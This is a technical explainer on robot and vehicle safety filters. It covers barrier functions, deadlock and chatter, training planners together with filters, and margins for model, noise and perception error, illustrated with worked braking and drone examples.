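Developers can combine training with a filter, but neither can protect an object that the sensors don't detect. If a depth camera detects the table behind a drinking glass but not the glass itself, the barrier function won't account for the glass, and a planner trained to avoid obstacles may well plan a motion through it.

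## How filtering changes the planner's behaviour

In some tests in the previous section, the filter prevented collisions but made the robot fail more tasks. In theory, a filter doesn't have to cause these extra failures. Hsu and colleagues show that engineers can design the filter without knowing the task, and the planner without considering safety, and still get the best performance any safe system could achieve.

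This result requires the least restrictive filter possible, one that overrides only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set. It also requires developers to optimise the planner with the filter in place.

With a least restrictive filter, the best planner for the filtered system is as good as the best safe planner. The filter never changes the actions of a planner that stays in the largest safe set, so the best safe planner performs equally well with or without it. No filtered planner can do better, because everything the filter lets through is safe.

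Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a 10-metre route through a gap or a 15-metre route around it, but the gap is too narrow for the robot to keep the required distance from the walls. A planner optimised without the filter chooses the short route, so when the filter is added, it stops the robot at the gap every time. A planner optimised with the filter learns the long route, because the robot never gets through the gap during training.

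*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to reinforcement learning. It proves that if a learning algorithm normally converges to the best planner, then with every action passing through the filter it converges to a planner that performs as well as the best safe one. Each training attempt must start inside the largest safe set, and the robot must use the same filter when deployed. The theorem covers performance at the end of training but not how long training takes.

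A diffusion planner with a barrier-function filter meets neither condition. The filter intervenes before it has to, as the braking example showed. The planner learned to imitate recordings made without a filter, so nothing in its training rewarded it for working well with one.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation teaches a planner what to do in the states that appear in its recordings. Suppose that in every recording of a task, the gripper stays within 3 centimetres of the same path. During operation, someone's hand comes close and the filter pushes the gripper 10 centimetres sideways. The recordings don't include this position, so the planner's next proposal may head in the wrong direction. If that direction is safe, the filter allows it, and the gripper moves even further from the recorded positions. Even a least restrictive filter can cause this, because any correction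 leads to a different state from the one the planner proposed.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured the effect of filtering on a real robot arm. A diffusion planner trained on 50 demonstrations had to put red blocks in a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77 per cent of 30 runs but broke the safety rule in every run. With a barrier-function filter, it succeeded in 43 per cent. Plots of the gripper's path show that the filter pushed the gripper out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the planner often failed to recover.

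With so few runs, the true loss could be anywhere from about 10 to 57 percentage points. In simulations with a ball moving around the table, average success fell from 70 to 4 per cent. A rate that low may partly reflect how the researchers set up the barrier-function filter.

### Deadlock

A filter can also stop a robot permanently. Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of one metre lies directly between a robot and its goal, with its centre three metres from the goal. The planner always proposes moving straight towards the goal at 1 m/s, and the filter solves the usual quadratic program with a decay rate of 1 per second.

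Once the robot is less than a metre from the obstacle, the filter limits its forward speed in metres per second to the remaining distance in metres. The robot slows down as it approaches, and five seconds later it is 7 millimetres away and almost stationary. At the boundary, the filter permits no forward velocity. The squared difference from the planner's action is 1 if the robot stands still and 1 + s² if it moves sideways at speed s. Standing still is therefore the closest permitted action, so the robot stays there permanently.

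Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give the exact condition for one. For a robot whose velocity the filter can set directly, it is

h(x) = 0 and u_planner(x) = −c∇h(x) for some c > 0.

The robot deadlocks when it is at the boundary and the planner's velocity points into the obstacle at right angles to its surface. The decay rate doesn't appear in this condition, so making the filter more or less cautious doesn't remove the deadlock.

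Mestres and colleagues also prove that a single obstacle in the plane always produces an odd number of these points, and therefore at least one, if the planner would otherwise reach the goal from everywhere. Some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, but a robot exactly on the dividing line passes on neither side.

If there is only one such point, it is unstable. In the example, a robot at the boundary but slightly off the centre line slides sideways, and its distance from the line doubles about every 0.9 seconds. From one millimetre off, it takes about eight seconds to move half a metre to the side. In practice, sensor noise would push the robot that first millimetre off the line, so it would stall for a while and then go round.

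Stable deadlocks are worse because they attract robots from a whole region. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found one with a single round obstacle. The obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and is centred three units above the goal. Their controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. In their simulation, robots that came down onto the top of the obstacle stopped there.

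Their controller combines goal-seeking and safety in one quadratic program, but the same numbers cause a deadlock with a separate filter. Suppose the planner proposes the velocity (−6x, −y). For a robot touching the obstacle at an angle θ from the top, the speed along the surface, away from the top, is

1.5 × 0 + sin θ (3 − 7.5 cos θ) = sin θ (3 − 7.5 cos θ).

This is negative for angles below about 66 degrees, so a robot that touches the obstacle in that range slides back to the top. The planner pulls the robot towards the centre line more strongly than the obstacle's curve carries it away.

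Other obstacle shapes and spaces cause further problems. Mestres and colleagues give one example in which every point along a stretch of boundary is a deadlock, and a three-dimensional example in which the system circles on the obstacle's surface forever. In *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) still describe predicting such behaviour as a challenging problem.

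These results assume a planner that always proposes the same action in the same state. A generative planner's randomness should soon move a robot off an unstable deadlock, but may not free it from a stable one. A planner that accounts for the obstacle will usually propose a way round it. The risk of deadlock is greatest when the filter enforces a constraint that the planner does not account for, such as avoiding an object that never appeared in its training data.

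Reis and colleagues remove deadlocks at the boundary by rotating the function that guides the robot to its goal whenever that function would point the robot straight at the obstacle. This requires a planner built on such a function, which rules out diffusion models. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) tune the planner and the filter together, using simulated runs of the filtered system. With five elliptical obstacles in a box, the original settings produced three stable deadlocks and one unstable one. After tuning, only unstable deadlocks remained, and every simulated robot reached the goal. But their planners were simple linear rules with a handful of parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works for a network with billions.

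### Chatter

If the filter pushes the robot back instead of stopping it, the robot may oscillate. Suppose a planner proposes to move towards a wall at 0.5 m/s, the filter checks ten times a second, and its fallback reverses at the same speed. The robot is 4 centimetres outside the minimum distance from the wall. The next step would cover 5 centimetres, so the fallback moves the robot back to 9 centimetres. The planner's action is now safe and returns the robot to 4 centimetres. This cycle repeats five times a second for as long as the planner proposes to move forward.

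Chatter wastes time and energy and can undermine the safety guarantee. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) point out that the guarantee depends on limits on the model's error, and engineers may have measured those limits without such rapid changes of command. A chattering drone may therefore behave in ways the filter's model doesn't allow for.

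A barrier-function filter prevents this oscillation by slowing the robot early, but it also blocks some safe actions. The planner's commands still conflict with the filter's limits, so a robot that would have oscillated in front of the wall stands still there instead.

Predictive filters can chatter even though they pick the action closest to the planner's, because they minimise only the current correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues change the objective to

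minimise w₀‖u_planner(x₀) − u₀‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖u_planner(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖²,

where the weights w set the importance of each of the next M corrections. The filter then makes a small correction early if this avoids a large one later. On a small real drone, looking ten steps ahead reduced the oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres.

The filter has to simulate the planner several steps ahead at every control cycle to predict its own future corrections. This takes little compute for a small network, but a diffusion planner that needs 100 milliseconds to produce an action can't run ten times per cycle. Another option is to penalise all rapid changes of command, but this also slows down fast movements that were safe.

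### Chunks of actions

When a planner outputs a chunk of actions, the later ones depend on the robot having carried out the earlier ones. Suppose a chunk contains ten one-centimetre movements towards a cup, followed by a command to close the gripper. If the filter blocks the first five movements because a hand is in the way, the remaining five move the gripper only halfway to the cup before it closes.

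Sending the robot positions instead of movements causes a different problem. If the targets are one centimetre apart and the filter blocks five steps, the sixth target is six centimetres away, and the arm has to cover that distance in the time meant for one centimetre. The filter may then have to intervene again because the arm is moving too fast.

The robot can limit the mismatch by discarding most of each chunk and generating a new one sooner. This requires running the planner more often, and it doesn't help if the correction has already moved the robot into a state unlike those in the planner's training data.

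### Slowing down along the planned path

Römer and colleagues' path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) deals with both problems by letting the filter change the arm's speed but not its path. PACS first turns the planned movements into a smooth trajectory that the arm's joints can follow. The filter then checks, up to a thousand times a second, a motion that continues briefly along this trajectory and then brakes to a stop on the same path.

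The check calculates every position the arm and the person could reach in that time, allowing for measurement errors and limits on how fast the person can move. If the arm might touch the person before it has stopped, the filter carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. This is a switching filter, and its guarantee follows from the same induction as the other filters' guarantees. For tasks that require contact, the filter limits the energy of the impact instead. When the robot feeds someone with a fork, the limit is 0.001 joules.

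In the block-sorting task, the planner succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with PACS, compared with 43 per cent with the barrier-function filter. Across three tasks (block sorting, taking blocks from a person's hand, and feeding), average success was 80 per cent with PACS and 79 per cent without any filter. The unfiltered robot violated the safety limits 56 per cent of the time, and the filtered one never did. Most of the feeding tests used a printed face instead of a person.

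Planning one trajectory through several actions also raised average success in simulation to 72 per cent, compared with 44 per cent when the same filter handled each action separately.

Slowing the robot down is harmless only if the planner still works when the robot moves slowly. Römer and colleagues therefore left velocity out of the planner's inputs, which could hurt performance in tasks where speed matters, such as catching a ball. Their software also has to convert gripper movements into joint movements, which reduced average success in simulation from 91 to 70 per cent even with the filter switched off.

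The method suits obstacles that move away. If someone leaves a box on the planned path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there unless the planner proposes another path. Römer and colleagues leave obstacles that stay in place to future work. The arm also never moves out of a person's way, so the safety rule has to allow a person to touch it while it is stationary.

Ku and Lyu's driving filter also changes only the speed, so the car can't swerve around an obstacle when it is too close to stop in time.

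### Planners that take the filter into account

Developers can build planners that need fewer interventions instead of changing how the filter intervenes. Hsu and colleagues describe a driving planner that includes the filter's safety condition in its calculations. When a small remote-controlled car edged towards the planner's vehicle, the vehicle swerved gently before the filter had to act. The drawback is that the planner now depends on the filter, so a change to the filter may require a change to the planner.

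Developers can also let the planner learn about the filter by training with it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to reinforcement learning on a drone:

- The filter corrects every action during training.
- The planner loses reward in proportion to the square of each correction.
- Every attempt starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

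The changes eliminated violations during training, shortened training and reduced chatter. A planner trained without the filter tracked its route poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with it flew more smoothly.

Training with the filter can make a planner dependent on it. If the filter always stops the drone at a wall, a planner that flies at the wall can earn the same reward as one that brakes by itself. The penalty discourages this, but if it is too large, the planner may avoid useful actions near the boundary. The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns only the reward, so it doesn't need a penalty, but it also doesn't rule out chatter unless the reward discourages it.

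Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car on two tasks: driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated its fallback until the car stopped, and it allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other, which relied on a learned safety value, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final planners performed at least as well as the unfiltered ones. Neither filter was exactly least restrictive, so the results suggest that a good approximation can be enough, at least for simple tasks.

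All of this requires reinforcement learning, with a reward for the task and many attempts, usually in simulation. Most diffusion and vision-language-action planners instead learn mainly from recordings. The closest equivalent for them would be to record people operating the robot with the filter switched on, so that the data include the filter's corrections and how to recover from them. Römer and colleagues note that existing collections of demonstrations don't include such data. Developers would have to record new demonstrations, and might have to repeat this after a major change to the filter.

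## Allowing for errors in the filter's model

A filter keeps a car safe even if the planner outputs random numbers, provided the filter's model is correct. If the real car brakes less sharply, responds later or is nearer to the obstacle than in the model, the proof no longer applies, and even a good planner can't restore the guarantee.

The braking car from the earlier sections is travelling at 15 m/s. A switching filter that assumes braking of 6 m/s² acts 18.75 metres from the obstacle, which is just in time on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 28.1 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at

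√(15² − 2 × 4 × 18.75) ≈ 8.7 m/s.

The monitor and the fallback both worked as designed, and only the braking figure was wrong.

Suppose the engineers now assume braking of 4 m/s², a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond, and a range sensor that may overestimate the distance by 2 metres. The car travels 4.5 metres during the delay, so the filter must act when the sensor reads

28.1 + 4.5 + 2 = 34.6 metres,

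which is nearly twice as far away. The earlier examples started with the car 30 metres from the obstacle. Under the new assumptions, that is already too close.

Smaller effects add a few more metres. If the planner is accelerating at 1 m/s² during the delay, the distance grows to 35.8 metres. A filter that runs ten times a second may also detect up to 0.1 seconds late that the car has crossed the threshold, which adds as much as 1.5 metres more. When engineers know the delay, the filter can predict the state the car will be in when the command takes effect, and check that state instead of the current one. If the delay varies, they have to allow for the longest one.

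On a dry road, this filter brakes about 16 metres earlier than necessary, and many of its interventions are false refusals. Most of the methods below are designed to keep the margin no larger than the real errors require.

### Bounding the worst case

The simplest remedy is to set a bound on the model's error and design for the worst error within it. Let w be the difference between how the state really changes and how the model predicts it will change, and suppose its size never exceeds w̄. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe a barrier condition that allows for this. With a constant decay rate γ, it is

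ḣ_model ≥ −γh + L·w̄,

where ḣ_model is the rate of change that the model predicts and L is the steepest slope of h. An error of size w̄ can lower h at a rate of at most L·w̄, and the extra term makes up for it. If the estimated state may be wrong by up to e, the filter must also keep h at or above L·e in the estimated state, because the true value may be lower by that amount.

An extra term is not enough if the error weakens the brakes themselves. With h = d − v²/12 and an acceleration that may be off by 2 m/s², the car's limit becomes

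a ≤ 6(γh/v − 1) − 2.

When h reaches zero, the filter requires braking of 8 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. The condition therefore has no solution at the point where the car most needs to brake. The engineers have to recompute the safe set for the weaker brakes, using h = d − v²/8. At 30 metres and 15 m/s, this leaves a margin of 1.9 metres instead of 11.25. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the problem because its calculation of the safe set already includes the disturbance.

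Zhao and colleagues note that worst-case filters are often overcautious because engineers have only a loose or uncertain bound to work with.

### Input-to-state safety

Input-to-state safety describes how far the system can leave the safe set as the disturbance grows. It applies to errors that act in the same way as the control, such as brakes that deliver less than the filter commanded. If the system receives u + w instead of u, the filter enforces

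ḣ_model ≥ −γh + s²/ε,

where s measures how strongly the action affects h, and ε is a number that the engineer chooses. A disturbance no larger than w̄ can lower ḣ by at most s·w̄, so the true rate is at least −γh + s²/ε − s·w̄. The last two terms are lowest when s = εw̄/2, where they add up to −εw̄²/4. It follows that h can never fall below

−εw̄²/(4γ).

The system stays in the original safe set when there is no disturbance, but a disturbance may push it outside by an amount that grows with the square of w̄. A smaller ε reduces this amount but makes the filter more conservative.

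In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a full-size lorry without its trailer. They streamed a recording of a hard-braking vehicle to the lorry's computer, so the lead vehicle behaved identically in every run. An ordinary barrier-function filter consistently failed to keep the required distance because the lorry's braking lagged behind the command. The actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s², so they set w̄ to 4.5.

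With ε fixed at 4, the lorry kept the required distance in three runs, but the formula guaranteed only that h would stay above −202.5 metres, a meaningless bound. With ε at 0.8, the guarantee was still only −40.5 metres, and the lorry followed 50 metres back instead of the intended 25. Shrinking ε as the lorry got closer to the boundary made the filter strictest where it mattered. This improved the guarantee to −4.38 metres, and the lorry followed only 4.7 metres further back than intended. In three runs, h never fell below 0.35 metres.

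Even the improved guarantee doesn't rule out a crash. The required distance at a standstill was 2 metres, so a shortfall of 4.38 metres would mean contact. The three runs are better evidence, but they all used the same braking event. A trailer, a heavy load or hot brakes could increase the lag beyond 4.5 m/s².

### Estimating the error during operation

A filter can use a smaller margin if it measures the error as it happens. A disturbance observer compares the measured acceleration with the predicted one and takes the smoothed difference as its estimate of the disturbance. The filter adds this estimate to its model and keeps a margin only for the error in the estimate. A steady crosswind then requires almost no extra margin, but after a sudden gust the estimate takes time to catch up.

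Adaptive filters instead estimate quantities in the model, such as mass or friction. Some start with a range of possible values and narrow it as measurements come in. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA-CBF* that the standard version never widens this range again. A filter that has narrowed its friction range on dry tarmac will keep that range when the car reaches a wet stretch.

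Their own filter discards old measurements quickly. It runs a bank of candidate models in parallel, adds up each model's prediction errors over the last few steps, and keeps every model whose total is within a set tolerance of the best. It then picks the action closest to the planner's that satisfies the barrier condition under all the models it kept. A tolerance of zero leaves only the best-fitting model, while a very large tolerance keeps the whole bank and makes this a worst-case filter.

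AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that the system stays safe under three main conditions:

- The bank always contains a model that is at least as pessimistic about h as the truth.
- The tolerance is large enough to keep that model.
- An action that satisfies all the constraints exists.

The proof doesn't provide a way to calculate a suitable tolerance during operation, so they chose it by experiment.

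They tested the filter on a small drone that flew past a cylinder while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. The bank held 250,000 combinations of wind forces, and the filter compared their predictions over the last three steps. The drone stayed out of the forbidden zone in all eight runs, but entered it in six of eight when the filter used a fixed model that left out the wind. They also used the bank to supply the model for a predictive controller with barrier constraints on a small racing car. On slippery plastic tyres, the car completed six laps with the bank but crashed with a fixed model fitted on rubber tyres.

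In a simulated comparison, a drone with an unknown load had to descend through five gates while the wind kept reversing.

| Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of models | 100% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive filter | 88% | 88% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Worst-case filter | 100% | 0% |

The worst-case filter avoided collisions only because the drone flew out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. The comparison also favours the bank, because its models included the load's effect on the controls, while the disturbance observer and the robust adaptive filter treated everything as an outside force. When a filter found no permitted action, the software carried out the planner's command unchanged. This happened before every collision with those two filters, and a proper fallback might have prevented some of them.

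None of these estimators could be relied on to protect the car on the wet road. While the car cruises, it moves the same way whether its tyres can brake at 4 or 6 m/s², so there is no error to measure. The difference appears only when the car brakes hard, at 18.75 metres, which is too late. A bank with zero tolerance, the setting in all the hardware experiments, would choose between the two models more or less at random. With a larger tolerance, it would keep both models, and the filter would brake early enough for the weaker braking.

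### Gaussian processes

Engineers can also use earlier test data to estimate the model's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to scattered measurements. For every state x, it gives an estimate μ(x) of the error and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and larger elsewhere.

Suppose the engineers start with a standard deviation of 2 m/s² for the error in braking and assume this error varies smoothly over speed differences of about 5 m/s. One precise braking test at 10 m/s reduces the standard deviation at 12 m/s to about 0.8 m/s². At 25 m/s it remains 2 m/s², because the test provides almost no information about that speed.

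The filter then uses

|error(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

as its disturbance bound, which makes it more cautious where there are few data. According to *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), this band contains the true error with high probability if the engineer tunes β properly and chooses a suitable kernel. The kernel is the function that specifies how similar the errors in two different states should be.

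*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes an early use of this method on a real quadrotor. In one flight, the drone was already in mid-air when its untrained controller began learning to fly, while a Hamilton-Jacobi filter protected it. In another, the filter started with a conservative model and enlarged its safe set as it collected data. The disturbance bound was a 95 per cent interval at each state, which is weaker than a 95 per cent guarantee for the whole flight.

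Another approach, used in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), is to draw multiple complete candidate models from the Gaussian process, plan with all of them, and discard any that new measurements contradict.

The smoothness assumption can fail on a road, where grip may drop abruptly at the edge of a puddle. A more serious problem arises if x doesn't include how wet the road is. After a thousand braking tests on dry roads at 15 m/s, σ at that speed will be tiny, and the filter will use the same narrow bound in the rain.

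### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration, which AnySafe used to set its similarity threshold, doesn't require any assumption about how errors vary from state to state. The engineer records n errors of the model, sorts them by size, and uses the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the margin. The next error will be within this margin with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 recorded errors and α = 0.05, for example, the margin is the 95th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95.

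The method assumes exchangeability, which means every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Ninety-nine stops on dry roads followed by one on a wet road don't meet this condition. A change of planner can also violate it, because a different planner takes the system into different states.

In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of changing the planner. They fitted a model to data from one planner and calibrated a margin that covered about 95 per cent of the model's errors. When they switched to planners they had trained by reinforcement learning, the same margin covered as little as 3 per cent of the errors on simulated drones.

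The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The original planner took almost the same action whenever it was in a given state, so the fitting procedure couldn't separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. In one drone model, the estimated effect of a motor on vertical speed had the wrong sign. When Kushwaha and Biron added more random variation to the actions during data collection, the typical coverage on the drones rose to between 88 and 96 per cent. Recalibrating the poor model on the new planner's data also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors then had too little power to meet some of the constraints reliably.

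Calibration therefore weakens one of the main advantages of a safety filter, that its guarantee holds for any planner. A margin calibrated on one planner's data may not hold after developers retrain the planner, so they have to check the margin again.

A good planner can also make errors in the filter's model hard to detect. In the drone tests, the planners trained with the filter came close to a constraint in at most 3 per cent of steps, and they were just as safe when the filter used no margin. Such tests show little about how well the filter would work with a worse planner.

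Engineers can apply conformal calibration to the filter's decisions as well as to its model. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses this calibration to choose when a learned filter should switch to its fallback.

### Small probabilities over a long drive

Small chances of failure per step add up over a drive, as an earlier example showed. Even with a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 per step and 20 independent steps a second, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is

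1 − (1 − 0.00001)^72,000 ≈ 0.51.

To reduce this to one in a million, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 72 billion. Conformal calibration at that level would need about 72 billion recorded errors, because with fewer, the position k lies beyond the end of the list. Kushwaha and Biron had this problem even with short simulated episodes, where their data would have required an infinite margin.

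In practice the steps aren't independent, because errors tend to cluster, for example on one wet stretch of road. Clustering reduces the share of hours that contain a failure, but a car on the wet stretch faces a far higher risk than average.

Kushwaha and Biron allowed for model errors by testing whole episodes with the planner and filter fixed. If at most 4 of 200 new episodes are unsafe, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of unsafe episodes is no higher than 5 per cent. This requires no assumption about the model's accuracy, but the test episodes must match the conditions of use, and a 5 per cent failure rate is far too high for a car.

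Errors accumulate within a single prediction too. If the real acceleration differs from the model's by a constant 0.5 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 6 centimetres after half a second and by 1.6 metres after 2.5 seconds. Filters that simulate a long manoeuvre therefore need larger margins towards its end. A barrier-function filter depends less on long predictions because it checks the current state. The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* did this 200 times a second. In that project's hardware tests, h still briefly became negative, and an extra physical margin prevented a collision.

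### Noise without a limit

Engineers often model gusts and sensor errors as Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that such noise will eventually push a system out of any bounded safe set, because a large enough shock is certain to come. A useful measure of safety is therefore the probability that the system leaves the set within a given number of steps.

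Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, compare two ways to bound this probability. Suppose a filter keeps the expected value of h from falling at any step. If h starts at 5 metres and can never exceed 10, the older bound puts the chance of failure at no more than

1 − 5/10 = 50 per cent,

however many steps the system takes. The newer bound also uses the size of the shocks. If h never drops more than m below its expected value in one step, and its standard deviation per step is at most σ, the chance of failure within K steps is at most

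(r/(q + r))^(q + r) · e^q, where q = h₀/m and r = Kσ²/m²,

and h₀ is the starting value of h. With m = 1 metre and σ = 0.1 metres, this gives 0.3 per cent for 100 steps. For 10,000 steps, or about eight minutes at 20 steps a second, it gives 88 per cent, and the older bound is the tighter one. The newer bound also requires a limit on the largest shock, which Gaussian noise doesn't have.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) had made a much stronger claim. According to one of its theorems, a filter acting in continuous time could keep a system with Gaussian noise safe forever with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of h was always at least −h. Several later papers relied on this theorem.

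*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted it with a simple counterexample. A particle moves at random along a line, with no control. Let h be its position, so that the safe region is everything to the right of zero. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is greater than −h everywhere in the safe region, so the condition holds. Yet the particle can still end up to the left of zero.

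So and colleagues also derive a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. Near the boundary, the filter must push the system inwards at an average speed of roughly σ²/h, where σ is now the strength of the continuous noise. If random motion typically shifts a robot by 10 centimetres in one second, the filter must push it away at 1 m/s when it is a centimetre from the boundary, and at 100 m/s when it is a tenth of a millimetre away. No real motor can keep meeting this condition as the robot gets closer to the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control must be unlimited at the boundary.

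Real gusts have a maximum strength, so a lasting guarantee is possible in principle. But it requires a worst-case bound, which the probabilistic model was meant to avoid.

### Other road users

The behaviour of other people is the hardest part of the filter's model to get right. Engineers can measure brakes and tyres on a test track, but they have no agreed bound on how pedestrians, cyclists and drivers will behave. Hess and colleagues cite unexpected pedestrian movements and erratic driving among the reasons nobody can specify every traffic situation in advance.

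Physics sometimes gives a usable limit. Alan and colleagues assumed that the vehicle in front of their lorry would never brake harder than 10 m/s², which is close to the limit for ordinary tyres. Physical limits are much less helpful for pedestrians. With the cautious assumptions above, the car at 15 m/s must start braking 34.6 metres, or about 2.3 seconds at that speed, before a point where someone might cross. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.5 metres and a person running at 4 m/s covers 9 metres. A filter designed for walking speed can ignore anyone more than about 3.5 metres from the car's path, but it won't protect a child who runs out from further away. A filter designed for running speed has to brake for almost everyone on the pavement. The IEEE standard described earlier lists the limits that a safety model needs, but the designer still has to choose the values.

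Other road users also react to how the car drives. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) found in simulation that a constant safety margin made a lorry keep a larger gap even at steady speed, and notes that this would probably invite other vehicles to cut in. When a vehicle cuts in, the gap suddenly shrinks, and the filter brakes to restore it, which makes room for another vehicle to cut in. A larger margin may therefore lead to more of the situations it was meant to protect against. Pedestrians who notice that a car always stops for them may also step out more readily.

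A worst-case bound covers people's reactions to the vehicle as long as they stay within it, because it allows for every possible sequence of actions. A probability estimated from recorded traffic doesn't account for these reactions, because the recordings show how people behaved around the vehicles that were there. If engineers calibrate a margin on those recordings, installing the filter with that margin can change how people drive and walk around the car. The new errors are then no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

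### Where the bounds come from

Engineers usually get the bounds on model error from data, and the data are scarcest where an error would be most dangerous. Alan and colleagues took their bound of 4.5 m/s² from measurements of one kind of braking event. The wind forces in AL-Sunni and colleagues' largest bank went up to 0.2 newtons in each direction, so the bank might contain no model pessimistic enough for a stronger gust. Hess and colleagues note that data from the edges of the operating domain are rare and expensive to collect, and that conditions can change afterward.

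A filter that works well adds to the shortage of data by keeping the car away from the boundary of the safe set, so recordings from normal driving contain very few states near it. Engineers can collect some of the missing data on purpose, for example by braking hard on a wet test track. But they can do this only for conditions they have thought of, and some of those, such as a child running in front of a car, are too dangerous to stage.

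Engineers could avoid the need for data by assuming the worst that physics allows, but the resulting distances would be impractical, as they were in Koopman and colleagues' calculations. On ice, a car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 112.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. To allow a shorter distance, the filter needs evidence that the road isn't icy, such as an estimate of friction from the car's sensors. The engineers then need data from icy roads to bound the error of that estimate.

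## Filtering from camera images with learned world models

The filters described so far receive the state as a list of numbers, such as a distance and a speed. A robot with cameras must estimate these numbers from images, and the estimates can be wrong. Engineers can add a margin for this error, as they do for errors in the model of motion. Or they can skip the estimation and train a filter that works on a latent, the compressed representation that an encoder makes of an image. Filters of this kind suit hazards such as spills, which are hard to describe with distances.

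### A margin for perception error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend barrier functions to states estimated from images. Let x̂ be the estimate and e the largest possible distance between it and the true state. The filter permits an action u only if

ḣ(x̂, u) ≥ −γh(x̂) + e(L₁ + L₂‖u‖).

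Here ‖u‖ is the size of the action, and L₁ and L₂ bound how quickly the terms in the barrier condition change with the state. L₂ covers the effect of the action.

In an earlier example, a wheeled robot had 0.3 metres to spare in front of a person and could approach at up to 0.3 m/s. For this robot, L₁ is 1 per second and L₂ is zero, so if its camera may overestimate the distance by 0.1 metres, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s. For a braking car, L₂ isn't zero, because an error in the estimated speed also makes the predicted effect of the brakes wrong, by an amount that grows with how hard the car brakes.

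Dean and colleagues prove that the true state stays in the safe set if some action always satisfies the condition, the bound e is correct and every image contains enough information to determine the state. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, using a learned model to estimate its position and tilt from images. The robot left the safe set with an ordinary barrier-function filter but stayed inside when the margin was added. The largest error in the run with the margin was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run.

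*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) repeats the comparison on a real Segway, with the error of a camera-based position estimate bounded at 0.4 metres. The ordinary filter kept the estimated position safe but let the true position become unsafe, whereas the robust filter kept both safe.

The bound has to come from data. In Dean and colleagues' model of learning errors, part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training images taken near the current state. Halving that part takes four times as many images, so they recommend collecting most of the images where the filter has the least room for error. If e is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that a valid function of this kind can be impossible to find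 even where an ordinary barrier function exists.

### Objects that the detector misses

A margin helps when a detector finds a pedestrian but places them half a metre from where they are. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is no position estimate to add a margin to. The filter then calculates h from only the objects that were detected, so on an otherwise empty road h could be hundreds of metres too large. For robots that track people with one camera, *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) also distinguishes errors in a person's position, which a margin can cover, from missed detections, which no stopping rule can react to.

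A tracker, which stores recently detected objects, can bridge short gaps in detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Engineers therefore have to show that long runs of misses are rare. They can't treat the misses as independent, because consecutive images look almost the same.

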